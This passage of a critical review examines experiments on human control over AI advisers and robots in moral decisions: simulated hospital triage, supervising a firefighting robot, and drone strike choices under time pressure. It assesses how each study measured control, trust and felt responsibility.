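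The advice presumably helped partly because it was reasonably good. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected that participants in the related experiment, where the advice was deliberately biased, lacked the control to correct it.

### Little time pressure in a difficult task

Some of the answers that went into the control score surprised Van den Bosch and colleagues. The volunteers said they had not felt too much time pressure, yet they rated the task as difficult. Many told the experiment leader that it was hard and that they were aware of the dilemmas, and some worried whether they had done the right thing.

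These answers need not conflict, since a choice can be hard even with plenty of time. But the professionals complained about the pace of the same kind of simulation. This may be because they had to think aloud, which takes time, while the volunteers apparently did not. People who have never done triage may also not know how much a careful decision requires, and so not notice that they lack the time for it. This study had no slower round for comparison either.

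An anonymous reviewer raised a more basic problem with the statement that "my decisions" had led to care being well distributed among all the patients. A participant with no influence over the program could still agree that the beds went to the right people. Another might read "my decisions" as excluding the program's, and rate only their own share of the work. The researchers concluded that the statement may be a poor indicator of control. The same objection applies to the similar statement about a good division of care in most cases. The remaining components of the score, overview and time pressure, are only conditions for control.

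The contentment ratings are also weak evidence of felt control. They averaged 3.1, which the researchers took as a sign that participants felt in control of the team's decisions. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, like most of the study's ratings, 3.1 is close to the midpoint. People can also be content with a decision they had no part in, as when a patient trusts a surgeon to decide.

### Why moral load fell

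Participants reported less moral load when the program decided alone than in any other round. The evidence is strongest for the comparisons with the advice and divided-work rounds, where chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4 times in 1,000. For the comparison with the solo round, the figure is about 13 in 1,000, which would no longer count as reliable after the usual correction for making six comparisons. Moral load did not differ reliably among the solo, advice and divided-work rounds.

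Part of the fall probably comes from the wording. Three of the four statements are about the participant's own choices and, as in the earlier study, participants made no choices in the pre-instructed round. Anyone who read those statements literally had to disagree with them, whatever they had felt while watching the program send a sick person home.

The remaining statement, about responsibility for the patients' well-being, does make sense in that round, but averaging it with the other three hides changes in it. Moral load falls by one point if a participant's rating of responsibility drops from 5 to 1 while the other three answers stay the same. It also falls by one point if responsibility stays at 5 and each of the other three answers drops by a point and a third. The first participant has stopped feeling responsible for the patients, while the second still feels responsible but is less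 distressed. A hospital would want to know which of these had happened, but it couldn't tell from this score.

Other answers point towards detachment. The volunteers liked the task least in the pre-instructed round, and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved. They also found the program less believable there than when it advised them or shared the patients. (The paper gives the chance of such differences in liking and believability as below 1 in 1,000. The reported statistics correspond to about 6 and 9 in 1,000, which is still reliable.)

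The professionals had reacted to the same design with open unease. The two groups were answering different questions, so the findings do not contradict each other. In interviews, the professionals complained that they could not overrule the program, whereas the volunteers rated discomfort about their own choices. People can feel no guilt about decisions they did not make and still be very unhappy that they could not stop them, so a low moral load score is not evidence that they are at ease with the arrangement. The groups also had different stakes, since someone who does triage in real life can imagine being held to account for a program's decisions more vividly than a student can.

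### One nurse's judgements as the standard

The researchers' design made full compliance impossible, which partly explains the low compliance rate of 54%. The nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a fourth severely ill patient arrived when the three intensive-care beds were full, and the nurse had marked only intensive care as compliant for that patient, every choice still open to the team counted as a violation. The score therefore partly reflects how the beds filled up, which differed between participants because each decision changed what was left for later patients.

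Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants coped cleverly with the shortage. Under the guidelines, a severely ill but fit patient should go to intensive care, but that patient might survive on the ward, so a participant who expected worse cases soon could save the bed for one of them. The researchers argue that breaking the guidelines for individuals in this way led to better compliance for the whole group. Later in the paper, they concede that the design cannot show whether participants used this strategy or whether it worked. If they did use it, each such decision counted against them under the nurse's standard.

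The study also relied on only one expert. Triage guidelines leave room for judgement, which was the reason for consulting an expert, and a second nurse might have disagreed about many of the 64 cards. The researchers recommend using several experts and asking them to judge each decision in its context.

None of this accounts for the differences between the designs, because the nurse's judgements applied to all of them, but it does affect how to explain them. The researchers attribute the better compliance in the advice and divided-work designs to the person making the final decision. But compliance was lowest in the solo round, where the person decided alone. Working with the program must therefore have helped, unless the volunteers improved with practice.

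Dividing the work may have helped by letting the person spend the available seconds on patients for whom the formula gave no good answer. The program applied the guidelines to the clear cases and passed on the close calls and the cases where beds had run out. When the program worked alone, it had to apply the formula to those patients too, and it complied less often. This is an argument for sharing work by difficulty, but it remains unproven because each round used a separate series of patients.

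### Values that predicted nothing

The measure of moral control failed, as the researchers acknowledge. In every round the average was close to zero on a scale from −1 to +1, so participants' stated values were unrelated to where patients ended up. The averages were −0.02 for the solo round, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 with divided work and −0.14 when the program decided alone. (The spread reported for the advice round, a standard deviation of 0.98, would mean that almost everybody followed their values in all 16 decisions or violated them in all 16. It is probably a misprint.)

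The researchers considered three explanations. Participants may have had no real convictions about whether marriage or gender should affect who gets a bed. The patient cards, with a computer-generated face and a few lines of biography, may have been too abstract to bring out any convictions. The researchers favour the third explanation, that their questions were too blunt, because asking people directly whether the old should come before the young does not make them think deeply. They would have preferred to draw out values through conversation or situations in which people have to choose.

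The pre-instructed round suggests that the scoring was also at fault. In that round, the program's formula included the participant's stated values and applied them to every patient, so a working measure should have given a clearly positive score, but the score was slightly negative. This is probably because the score depended on who the patient was and where they were sent, but not on how ill they were. For example, a participant who favours married people gets −1 for sending home a married man with mild symptoms, although a sensible physician would not have put him in intensive care.

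Under the program's formula, preferences could move most patients very little. Severe symptoms count for 2 points more than mild ones, while a preference about gender adds or subtracts at most 0.2. Preferences decide cases near a threshold, like those of the librarian and the nurse, and hardly affect the others. An experimenter would have to look at choices between equally ill patients to see whether people's values are at work.

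So one of the measurement's three parts did not work, one may not have measured control, and one measured the team's results against a disputable standard. The researchers still regard the measurement as a practical starting point, and it was easy to administer. Its most useful result so far is that the parts disagreed, which a questionnaire alone could not have shown.

### Broader claims in the abstract

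In their abstract, Van den Bosch and colleagues write that participants who received advice or divided the patients "felt more engaged, were able to exercise more control" and complied better with the guidelines. The results support the claim about compliance. The claim about engagement rests on participants' ratings of how much they liked the task and their remarks to the experiment leader, which are reasonable but modest evidence.

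The phrase about control is easy to misread. The researchers designed those rounds to let participants do more than in the pre-instructed round, where they could only watch, but participants did not reliably report more control. In the results section, the researchers write that the design did not affect how much control people experienced. That slightly overstates the result, since 19 people are too few to establish that there was no effect.

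The researchers also conclude that their measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between the designs. Their evidence is that people found the pre-instructed program less believable, less engaging and less morally burdensome, but their description of the method lists these ratings under participants' perception of the task, separately from subjective control. They add that people were more likely to be discontent with the pre-instructed program's decisions. The average rating was lowest for that program, but differences of that size would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time. Neither of the two scores intended to measure subjective control distinguished the designs.

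### Asking about control and trust directly

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems with plainer questions. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people from the student and research community at Delft steer a simulated car that partly drove itself along a country road. On each automated drive, the car would have hit a motorcyclist if the driver had not stepped in. After every drive, within minutes of the event, participants gave separate ratings from 1 to 10 to statements including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle", one about responsibility, and one about trust.

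Asking drivers directly how much control they felt did not make their ratings match their behaviour. George and colleagues had predicted that drivers who reacted faster to the failure would feel more in control, but slower reactions went along with higher ratings. Perhaps confident drivers wait longer before they correct the car, or a late but successful rescue feels like mastery. The study does not show which explanation is right, and its organisers regard it more as a test of a method than as a finding about drivers. Still, the result makes it less likely that the mismatch in the triage study came only from a badly written questionnaire.

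The triage study had no question about trust, which Van den Bosch and colleagues consider an omission. They suggest asking about trust as a kind of contract, in which the person relies on the machine to do a specified thing in specified circumstances. General goodwill towards a machine is less precise and can be hard to lose. They cite an experiment in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate even after it had recommended something unethical.

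Without such a question, the answers from the divided-work round are hard to interpret. A volunteer who left most patients to the program and reported good control might have judged the program competent, or might have been too busy to think about it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman asked about both trust and control when they had people supervise a robot in a simulated fire.

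## Seventy-two people supervise a firefighting robot

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people supervise two robots in simulated fires. The robots followed the same rules, except that one made far more of the morally difficult decisions itself. After each fire, participants answered questions about trust, control and responsibility. The researchers also logged every time someone overruled the robot, tested how well participants understood the situation, and combined several of these measures into one score for meaningful human control.

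The researchers recruited participants through their university and personal contacts and did not look for firefighters. Most participants were between 25 and 34 and had a degree. Each session took place in person and lasted about an hour.

On a laptop, the participant watched a map of 14 offices while the robot searched them for victims and put out fires. The building could burn for 150 simulated minutes, or 15 real minutes, before it collapsed. Four kinds of decision came up: whether to keep searching or concentrate on the fire, whether to put out a fire before evacuating mildly injured people beside it, whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim. Each time, the robot announced whether it or the participant should decide. The participant could overrule this by taking a decision back from the robot or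 handing one over to it.

### How the robots chose which decisions to keep

The robots predicted how morally sensitive people would find each decision, on a scale from 0 to 6, and passed on the decisions with high ratings. Firefighters in Rotterdam, whose brigade already works with a robot, had told the researchers which features of a fire matter most. Another 54 people had then rated situations in which those features varied, and the researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. For sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim, the formula was:

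sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes left before collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is near the source of the fire)

Suppose the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. The rating is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. The less autonomous robot handed the participant every decision it rated above 3.5, so it would ask. The more autonomous robot did this only above 5.0, so it would decide by itself. With 25 minutes left, the rating would be 5.22, and both robots would ask.

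The 54 people had also said how comfortable they would be with a robot making each decision, and on average their comfort turned into discomfort at a rating of 4.2. Verhagen and colleagues therefore treat 4.2 as the point from which a person should decide, and they placed one threshold below it and one above. By that standard, the more autonomous robot kept some decisions that the participant should make, including the rescue rated 4.47, and the participant had to notice this and take them back.

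Each participant worked with both robots, in varying order, but saw only one of three kinds of explanation. Everyone saw the situation, the options, who would decide and the predicted rating. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the rating. The third group saw possible good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written in advance.

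### Decisions left with the robot

When the more autonomous robot kept a decision despite a rating of 4.2 or higher, participants took it back only 27% of the time. The standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so many people probably took back none and a few took back more than half.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to act on the responsibility they had assumed. Some may not have known that there was anything to correct. Only 38 of the 72 (53%) noticed any difference between the robots, although one passed 71% of decisions to them and the other 19%. Judging from the reported statistics, each fire involved about 13 decisions, so participants made roughly nine of them with one robot and two or three with the other. A supervisor who has not noticed that a robot is making four-fifths of the moral decisions is unlikely to meet the tracing condition, which requires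 somebody who understands what the machine does.

Other participants left decisions with the robot on purpose. In interviews with 22 of the 72, people who had not intervened mostly said they trusted the robot and found it competent, predictable and ethical. The 4.2 figure is an average from a different group of people, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can say objectively when a person should take over. Someone who looked at the rescue rated 4.47 and judged that the robot could handle it had exercised control by delegating, but this looks the same in the logs as a decision the person never looked at.

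The paper's main conclusion is that people would rather be more involved than have a more autonomous robot. Among the 38 who noticed a difference, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other, and 5 had no preference. If people had no preference, a split as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8% of the time. The evidence from all 72 is stronger. They reported agreeing more with how the less autonomous robot divided decisions, and they overruled it less often. But people left most of the disputed decisions with the more autonomous robot, so part of their agreement may have been a habit of accepting whatever the robot proposed.

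Opinions of a robot can also depend on whether people work with it or watch it. In a later study in Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), a real robot proposed three places to search and a person chose among them. The four people who tried this in person liked it very much. Another 26 people who watched videos rated this arrangement worse than steering the robot by joystick on workload, situation awareness and ease of use. The contrast is only suggestive because the groups differed in size, and one answered in interviews and the other on scales. It still gives a reason to prefer answers from people who did the task, as Verhagen's 72 participants did.

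### Why consequences made people step in

Participants who saw the possible consequences overruled the robots more than the other two groups did, mostly by taking decisions back. With the more autonomous robot, the share of decisions they took back rose once the sensitivity rating passed 4.1. In the other groups, that share stayed flat however sensitive the decision was.

The effect of explanation on behaviour was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also treated about 1,900 decisions as independent, although they came from only 72 people. However, a separate analysis that compared participants instead of single decisions found an effect in the same direction, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

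Verhagen and colleagues suggest that seeing the consequences reminded people of their responsibility for what would happen next. People need some idea of what a choice may lead to before they can take responsibility for it. A list of outcomes gives them that idea, while a breakdown of the rating explains only why the robot considers the case sensitive. The interviews fit this account. When people explained why they had taken decisions back from the robot, five reasons in the consequences group concerned human control and responsibility, compared with four in the group that saw the breakdown and none in the group that saw neither. One participant said that an agent "should not make highly sensitive decisions". These counts are very small, though, and the consequences and breakdown groups differed by only one reason.

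Showing consequences may also have worked better for less flattering reasons. A list of consequences gives people part of the reasoning they need to decide, so they can take the decision back faster under time pressure. Reading that firefighters might be hurt could also simply alarm people. The visual format alone cannot explain the difference, because the researchers matched the look of the breakdown to the consequences as closely as possible. The consequences appeared as pictures, which the health professionals in the triage study had asked for when they skipped written explanations.

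The explanations had no detectable effect on trust or on the combined control score, although the researchers had predicted that people who saw consequences would have more control.

### Nearly everyone saved the victims

Participants rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, and most rescued all of them. The researchers had tuned the task to be challenging but achievable because they did not want failures to affect trust. Neither the robot's autonomy nor the type of explanation made a detectable difference in how many victims participants rescued.

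As a result, we can learn almost nothing from the rescue rates about which arrangement works better. If the consequences helped people choose well, those people had hardly any room to do better than the others. The worst mistake also couldn't harm the firefighters in the simulation, because they always turned back when a participant sent them into conditions that were too dangerous. And both robots followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible, so decisions left to the robot were usually reasonable.

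The low rate of intervention therefore did no visible harm in this experiment, but it might do a lot of harm with a robot that sometimes broke the guidelines. The researchers do not report how many of the participants' own decisions followed the guidelines, though they could have checked this, as Van den Bosch and colleagues did in the triage study with 21 volunteers.

### A score set by its lowest part

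The combined score comes from research on automated driving. An evaluator rates several things a person needs to have control, and the lowest rating becomes the overall score. The reasoning is that doing well on one cannot make up for lacking another, so a driver who understands the car but has fallen asleep does not control it.

Verhagen and colleagues used five parts and converted each to a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses an invented participant, Noor, who has just supervised the more autonomous robot. The last column gives the real share of cases, across both robots, in which each part scored lowest.

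| Part | How the researchers measured it | Noor's result | Converted | How often it was the lowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced control | Seven statements, rated 1 to 5 | Average 2.71 | 0.43 | 19% |
| Involvement | Quiz about the fire | 6 of 8 right | 0.75 | 19% |
| Understanding of the robot | Quiz about the robot | 5 of 8 right | 0.63 | 39% |
| Interaction with the robot | Share of decisions handled correctly by the researchers' rules | 10 of 13 | 0.77 | 10% |
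| Understanding of moral responsibility | Two ratings from 1 to 7, for oneself and for the robot | 7 and 1, average 4 | 0.50 | 12% |

Noor's score is 0.43, or 43%. Better quiz results would not have changed it, because only the lowest part counts.

That lowest part is a seven-statement version of the questionnaire from the health professionals' study, and it still has no statement about feeling in control. Noor strongly agrees that she felt time pressure and that she felt responsible for the people in the building (5 each). She agrees that it was hard to keep an overview, that she made decisions she would not want to make in real life, that she felt uncomfortable, and that her decisions mostly led to good outcomes (4 each). She is neutral on whether the guidelines were inconclusive (3). Five of the statements describe problems, so agreeing with them has to lower the control score, and a 5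 becomes a 1. Her seven scores then add up to 19, which gives the average of 2.71.

The paper does not mention this reversal, but Verhagen and colleagues attribute low results on this part to time pressure and the demands of a busier role, which makes sense only if they reversed the answers. Without the reversal, Noor's average would be 4.14, and people would appear to have had more control the more rushed and uncomfortable they were.

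The average score was 50.58% with the less autonomous robot and 46.90% with the more autonomous one. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is under four points, while scores typically varied by 10 to 12 points from person to person. The researchers call both results moderate. They give no average for the seven statements alone, so the paper does not show which robot people reported more control with.

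### What lowers the score

If Noor had done everything the same but felt calm, and had disagreed (2) that she was rushed and had trouble keeping an overview, the first part of her score would rise from 0.43 to 0.61. Under the scoring rules, a person who makes the same decisions under stress gets a lower score for control, as does a person who finds it painful to leave a victim behind. Stress can take control away by leaving no time to think, but it can also be a sign that a person is doing the supervising.

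In the experiment, the seven statements were the lowest part in 26% of cases with the less autonomous robot, which gave people more to do, and in 12% with the other. They were also the lowest part more often for people who saw the consequences (24%), who took back the most decisions, than for the other two groups (16% to 17%). Verhagen and colleagues attribute this to the extra mental effort and recommend more training. Feeling busy offset part of what people gained by intervening, which may help to explain why seeing the consequences did not raise the combined score.

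Even the calm Noor would score only 0.50, because the researchers measured responsibility by averaging how morally responsible participants held themselves for bad outcomes and how responsible they held the robot. Noor takes all the responsibility herself (7) and gives the robot none (1). A participant who blamed only the robot would also score 0.50, while someone who held both fully responsible would score 1.

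This is the opposite of what the part is supposed to measure. The paper argues that explanations should make people aware of their own responsibility, not lead them to hold the robot accountable. The appendix gives both questions but does not mention reverse-scoring the second. If the researchers did not reverse it, nobody who saw the robot as a mere tool could score above 50% overall. The questions came from *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with drones that kept the answers about the person and the machine separate.

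The way the interaction part of the score is calculated favours the less autonomous robot. With that robot, the only mistakes were taking back decisions with low ratings and handing over decisions with high ones. A participant who never pressed a button therefore made no mistakes with it, but lost points with the more autonomous robot on every decision rated between 4.2 and 5.0. Accordingly, interaction was the lowest part of the score in 1% of cases with the less autonomous robot and in 19% with the more autonomous one.

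This is defensible because a robot that asks whenever it should spares the supervisor from having to catch its errors. But that advantage follows directly from where the researchers set the thresholds, so participants could hardly have produced any other result on this part.

Participants most often missed a high control score because of the quiz about the robot. Four of its eight questions tested their memory of what the robot had found and where, such as which victim was in office 9. The other four asked how the robot allocated decisions and what it would do next. This knowledge matters more for control, because a supervisor can look up an office number on the map. A participant who knew exactly when the robot would ask for help could still get a lower control score for remembering the victims poorly.

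### Five experts on scoring control

Before the experiment, Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts whether control can be scored. The experts were an engineer, a lawyer, a human-factors specialist and two computer scientists, all of whom had published on meaningful human control. They spent an hour and a half online discussing six deliberately provocative statements, including one in favour of a pass mark for the lowest-part method.

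Most of them thought the method useful, and none knew a better way to quantify the tracing condition. One called it a first step towards evaluating "something which in itself is not quantifiable". All rejected the pass mark. They saw control as a matter of degree and thought designers should aim for the highest score they can reach, because the ratings are too subjective to support a cut-off. One argued that a threshold automates a judgement that people ought to make.

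They also agreed that the overall score hides information and that one should look at every part. Verhagen illustrates this with two operators rated on a scale that starts at 0. An overloaded operator scores 3 for using control, 3 for involvement, 4 for understanding the robot, 0 for interacting with it and 4 for understanding the responsibility. An inexperienced operator scores 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, in the same order. The overloaded operator looks worse, with an overall score of 0 against 2, but has only one problem, which the robot might solve by sending fewer messages. The inexperienced operator is weak in three areas.

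The experiment followed some of this advice by reporting how often each part was the lowest. Its scoring rules counted unnecessary interventions as errors, although two of the experts had said that these do little harm to control and that what matters is whether people step in when they need to. The 27% figure is the measure the experts had favoured, the share of necessary interventions that people made. It exists only for the more autonomous robot because the other one passed all such decisions to people.

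The experts partly support the score's treatment of overload. All five said that an operator missing a decision because of overload indicates a lack of control. One explained that a person needs "the ability to intervene in time and in a proper fashion". This supports counting missed decisions and asking why they happened, but it does not justify taking points from someone who felt rushed and still missed nothing.

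Most of the experts thought that measuring control numerically is useful but very hard to do accurately, and two said it can also be assessed without numbers. All five considered it very important to know why an operator had failed to notice that a decision was morally sensitive. If the operator could not have noticed, the designer may be more responsible than the operator. Verhagen and colleagues had planned to measure the understanding of responsibility in an interview, which could have revealed such reasons. In the experiment, they used the two ratings instead. They interviewed 22 people to explain behaviour, but the interviews did not affect the score.

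### Capable but less moral

The researchers measured trust by asking participants to rate each robot from 0 to 7 on 16 words or phrases. Eight concern capacity ("reliable", "skilled" and "predictable", for example) and eight concern morality ("sincere", "principled" and "has integrity", for example). Participants could also answer that a word did not fit.

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot (5.81 against 5.44). Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5 times in 1,000. Their capacity trust in it was also slightly higher (5.92 against 5.65), but that difference could easily be due to chance, whereas Verhagen and colleagues had predicted a reliable one. They suggest that capacity trust depends mainly on how well a robot performs, and both robots followed the guidelines and saved the victims. People may see a robot that makes sensitive decisions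 itself as less ethical but no less competent.

That is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether autonomy affects moral trust more than capacity trust. The two gaps, 0.37 and 0.27 points, are close enough that they are weak evidence of this.

The experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues provides better evidence that the two kinds of trust can diverge, because it compared a machine with a human. In the online study, 428 people played drone operators. Some had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that the wreck might kill people on the ground. Others had to deliver gas masks to one of several places after an explosion at a chemical factory. For each decision, participants had 30 seconds to choose among three locations, each with a number of people and a probability.

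In one rescue problem, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. The first is the most likely to succeed but would save about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others, so reasonable people can disagree about which is best. Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert, in random order. The two experts' advice was of equal quality. Half of their suggestions were for the option most likely to succeed, and half were for the one with the best average result. Neither expert suggested a clearly bad option.

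Participants trusted the AI's capacity more than the human expert's (5.66 against 5.15) and its morality less (4.46 against 5.00). The gap in capacity trust was larger relative to the spread of the answers. On average, about 121 participants said that a given moral word did not fit the AI, compared with about 45 for the human expert.

The scale leaves out any word that a participant marks as not fitting, so a person who considers machines incapable of integrity does not lower the AI's moral trust score. The 4.46 therefore includes only ratings of words that participants thought could apply to the AI. Verhagen and colleagues used the same rule for their robots and do not report how many answers it removed.

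On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study rated the human expert's responsibility at 4.39 and the AI's at 2.64. They rated their own responsibility the same with either expert, so they did not make up for the AI's lower share by taking on more. Some of the responsibility they did not give the AI seems to have gone to its programmer (3.69) and seller (3.81). The researchers did not ask about the people who had trained or employed the human expert. If they had, participants might have shifted some of the human's responsibility to those people as well.

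Lower moral trust did not make people rely less on the AI. In the first two decisions, participants departed from each expert's advice about half the time, with no reliable difference between the two. By the fourth, they departed from the human's suggestion in 43% of cases and from the AI's in 38%. It is puzzling that the researchers treat this 5-point gap as highly reliable but a 6-point gap in the second decision as chance. They conclude that trust in the AI's abilities outweighed doubts about its morality. Neither expert had made an obvious mistake, so participants had little reason to lose that trust.

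Trust, reliance and felt responsibility also did not differ reliably between participants whose expert only advised and those whose expert would decide unless they objected. Verhagen's participants did respond to a robot's autonomy, perhaps because each worked with both robots, which passed on very different shares of the decisions to them. In the drone experiment, each person saw only one version, and the instructions told everybody that they were ultimately responsible. The drone researchers consider the difference between their two versions subtle, and suspect that taking the person out of the decision altogether would matter more.

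They also point out that people use mental shortcuts more when time is short, such as assuming that a machine is objective. That might explain why participants relied on an adviser whose morality they doubted. The experiment could not test this explanation because everybody had the same 30 seconds.

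## Deciding on drone strikes in 4 or 15 seconds

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone pilots deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had 15 seconds for half of the decisions and 4 for the other half. In some blocks they decided alone, and in others an AI recommended what to do. The triage studies never varied the pace, so they could not compare decisions made under different time limits.

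Each participant faced 180 decisions. A third were morally hard, a third were clear cases for attacking, and a third were clear cases for holding fire. When the AI took part, its recommendation appeared after the participant had gone through the scenario's details but before the final choice. The participant pressed a button, saw a picture of a good or bad outcome, and marked how responsible they felt on a line from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible"). If time ran out, the next scenario began.

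The researchers expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI, and people with an AI to feel less responsible.

### How officers sorted the scenarios

The preprint *Split-Second Decisions* seems to describe the same task. According to its supplement, the researchers wrote 128 scenarios that varied the importance of the target, the risk to civilian buildings, the number of civilians in danger and the risk to them, the risk to allied troops, and the consequences of acting or holding back. Five officers judged 30 of these easy (15 clear attacks and 15 clear refusals) and 55 morally demanding. The supplement does not account for the other 43.

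Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55 demanding situations. The researchers kept 15 situations in which at least one officer would attack. The officers chose to attack 20% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of hesitation and therefore of moral difficulty.

That reading is open to doubt. Five officers judging 15 situations give 75 answers, and 20% of those is 15, or one per situation. If the figure refers to the situations that the researchers kept, exactly one of the five officers wanted to attack in each. Four of five officers choosing not to attack every time looks more like a settled view than hesitation. The participants in the conference paper attacked in 60% of the hard cases. If they saw these same situations, they chose to attack three times as often as the officers whose answers had defined the cases as hard.

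### Probably not two independent experiments

The conference paper and the preprint both describe cadets and officers who play drone operators, with and without an AI, under high and low time pressure. Both use the same three kinds of scenario, with 15 of each. This overlap suggests a single experiment. But according to the preprint's abstract, the AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong, so that the researchers could measure over-reliance, and the conference paper never mentions wrong advice. The conference paper may have left out part of the design, or the preprint may report a later experiment with new participants.

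The number of participants could help settle whether the two papers use the same data, but the preprint's abstract and supplement do not give it. Their findings on felt responsibility partly differ, which would be odd if they came from the same answers, though different analyses of the same data can produce different findings. The two papers should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

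### Decisions changed less than responsibility

Participants attacked in 96% of the clear attack scenarios, 60% of the hard ones and 2% of the scenarios that called for restraint. The conference paper reports only one influence on attacks, the type of scenario. *Split-Second Decisions* states explicitly that time pressure did not significantly change people's moral decisions.

The conference paper has no evidence on over-reliance, because it does not report how often participants agreed with the AI. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower responsibility ratings under time pressure support the idea that hurry may lead to over-reliance, but the ratings cannot show this, because a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed any advice.

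In the preprint, participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it, and time pressure did not make this effect larger. The abstract gives no percentages, so it is unclear how many of the AI's errors people caught or how large an increase under time pressure the study could have missed.

Responsibility ratings did change in the conference paper, and the study design separates the effect of advice from that of time.

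| Comparison | Higher rating | Lower rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone or with the AI | 75.2 (alone) | 69.1 (with the AI) | 6.1 |
| 15 or 4 seconds, all scenarios | 73.3 (15 seconds) | 70.8 (4 seconds) | 2.4 |
| 15 or 4 seconds, hard scenarios only | 73.8 (15 seconds) | 70.3 (4 seconds) | 3.5 |

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for advice about 2 times in 1,000, and one as large as the one for time about once in 100. Both differences are fairly consistent from person to person, but they are small on a 200-point scale. Having an AI adviser lowered felt responsibility about two and a half times as much as cutting the time from 15 seconds to 4 did. The effect of time was larger in the hard cases. In the two easier kinds of scenario, the averages imply a drop of only about 1.9 points.

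The conference paper does not report whether time pressure lowered felt responsibility more when the AI was advising. The preprint reports that responsibility fell with the AI "especially under high time pressure", but concludes that time pressure alone may not predict a diminished sense of responsibility. Both accounts could be right if time pressure mattered mainly in the blocks with advice, since those blocks would lower the average for all the four-second decisions. The preprint also reports that participants seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI's advice was wrong, perhaps because a visible error reminded them that the decision was theirs.

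Several features of the design could have made the effect of time harder to detect. If the researchers used only 15 scenarios of each kind, each participant probably saw every scenario four times, and may have remembered in a four-second block what they had decided earlier with 15 seconds. Participants also rated their responsibility after seeing the attack's outcome, so some ratings may reflect relief or regret.

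The reported statistics imply that the analysis of attacks used 28 of the 36 participants and the analysis of responsibility used 34. The paper does not explain why, or report how many decisions timed out. If participants let the hardest choices expire in the four-second blocks, the results leave out the decisions that the time limit affected most.

### How tight is a four-second limit?

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment by the same group, gave 31 Belgian cadets 15 seconds for each decision and varied how much the machine did. The cadets took 4.6 seconds on average over the morally hard decisions and 2.3 to 2.8 seconds over the easy ones. For a task like that one, 15 seconds is plenty of time, while a four-second limit would cut off many of the hard decisions but few of the easy ones. This fits the larger effect of time in the hard cases.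 The scenarios in the later experiment listed more kinds of risk, though, so they probably took longer to read.

The cadets in the earlier experiment saw a radar grid with groups of ten allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. If they left an enemy alone, five allied soldiers would die. An attack would kill the enemy but also put each nearby group at a risk of death, which fell with distance from 50% to 10%. With 20 soldiers at a 30% risk, an attack would kill 6 of them on average, so holding fire was better. With 10 soldiers at a 40% risk, it would kill 4 on average, so attacking was better.

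In one block the computer only marked the danger zone. In another it added a 12-step scale of the risk to allies. In the third it recommended whichever option had the lower expected losses.

After each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions. The average fell from 84 with the marked zone to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, on the same scale from −100 to 100. The drop from 72 to 59 narrowly missed statistical significance. An indirect measure of the sense of agency, based on how people judge short time intervals, did not change with the amount of help.

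The 25-point drop is about four times the effect of the AI in the timed experiment. One reason may be that these cadets gave a single rating for a whole block of 45 decisions, which may have led them to think about how the work was shared. People who rate each decision right after pressing the button may think mostly about that action.

The cadets attacked in 54% of the hard cases. The researchers treat this roughly even split as a sign of moral conflict, but choosing whichever option had the lower expected losses would have produced almost the same split. Attacking had the lower expected losses in seven of the 15 hard combinations, holding fire had them in seven, and one was a tie, so a cadet following this rule would have attacked 47% to 53% of the time, depending on the tie. The cadets chose the option with lower losses in 84% of the hard cases, so many of them were probably comparing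 expected losses, and the researchers concede that the task may have made this too easy.

The recommendation was always correct by this rule, so a cadet who followed it was not relying on it too much, at least by the standard of expected losses. The experiment shows that a machine's help can lower felt responsibility even when its advice is good, but not whether people would catch bad advice.

### Looking before or after the advice

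Experiments outside the military have tested people under time pressure with aids that make mistakes. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants searched X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one.

When people received the aid's advice before inspecting the image, the shorter time harmed their performance as much as it harmed that of people working alone. When the advice came after they had inspected the image, the shorter time harmed only people without an aid. Even so, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

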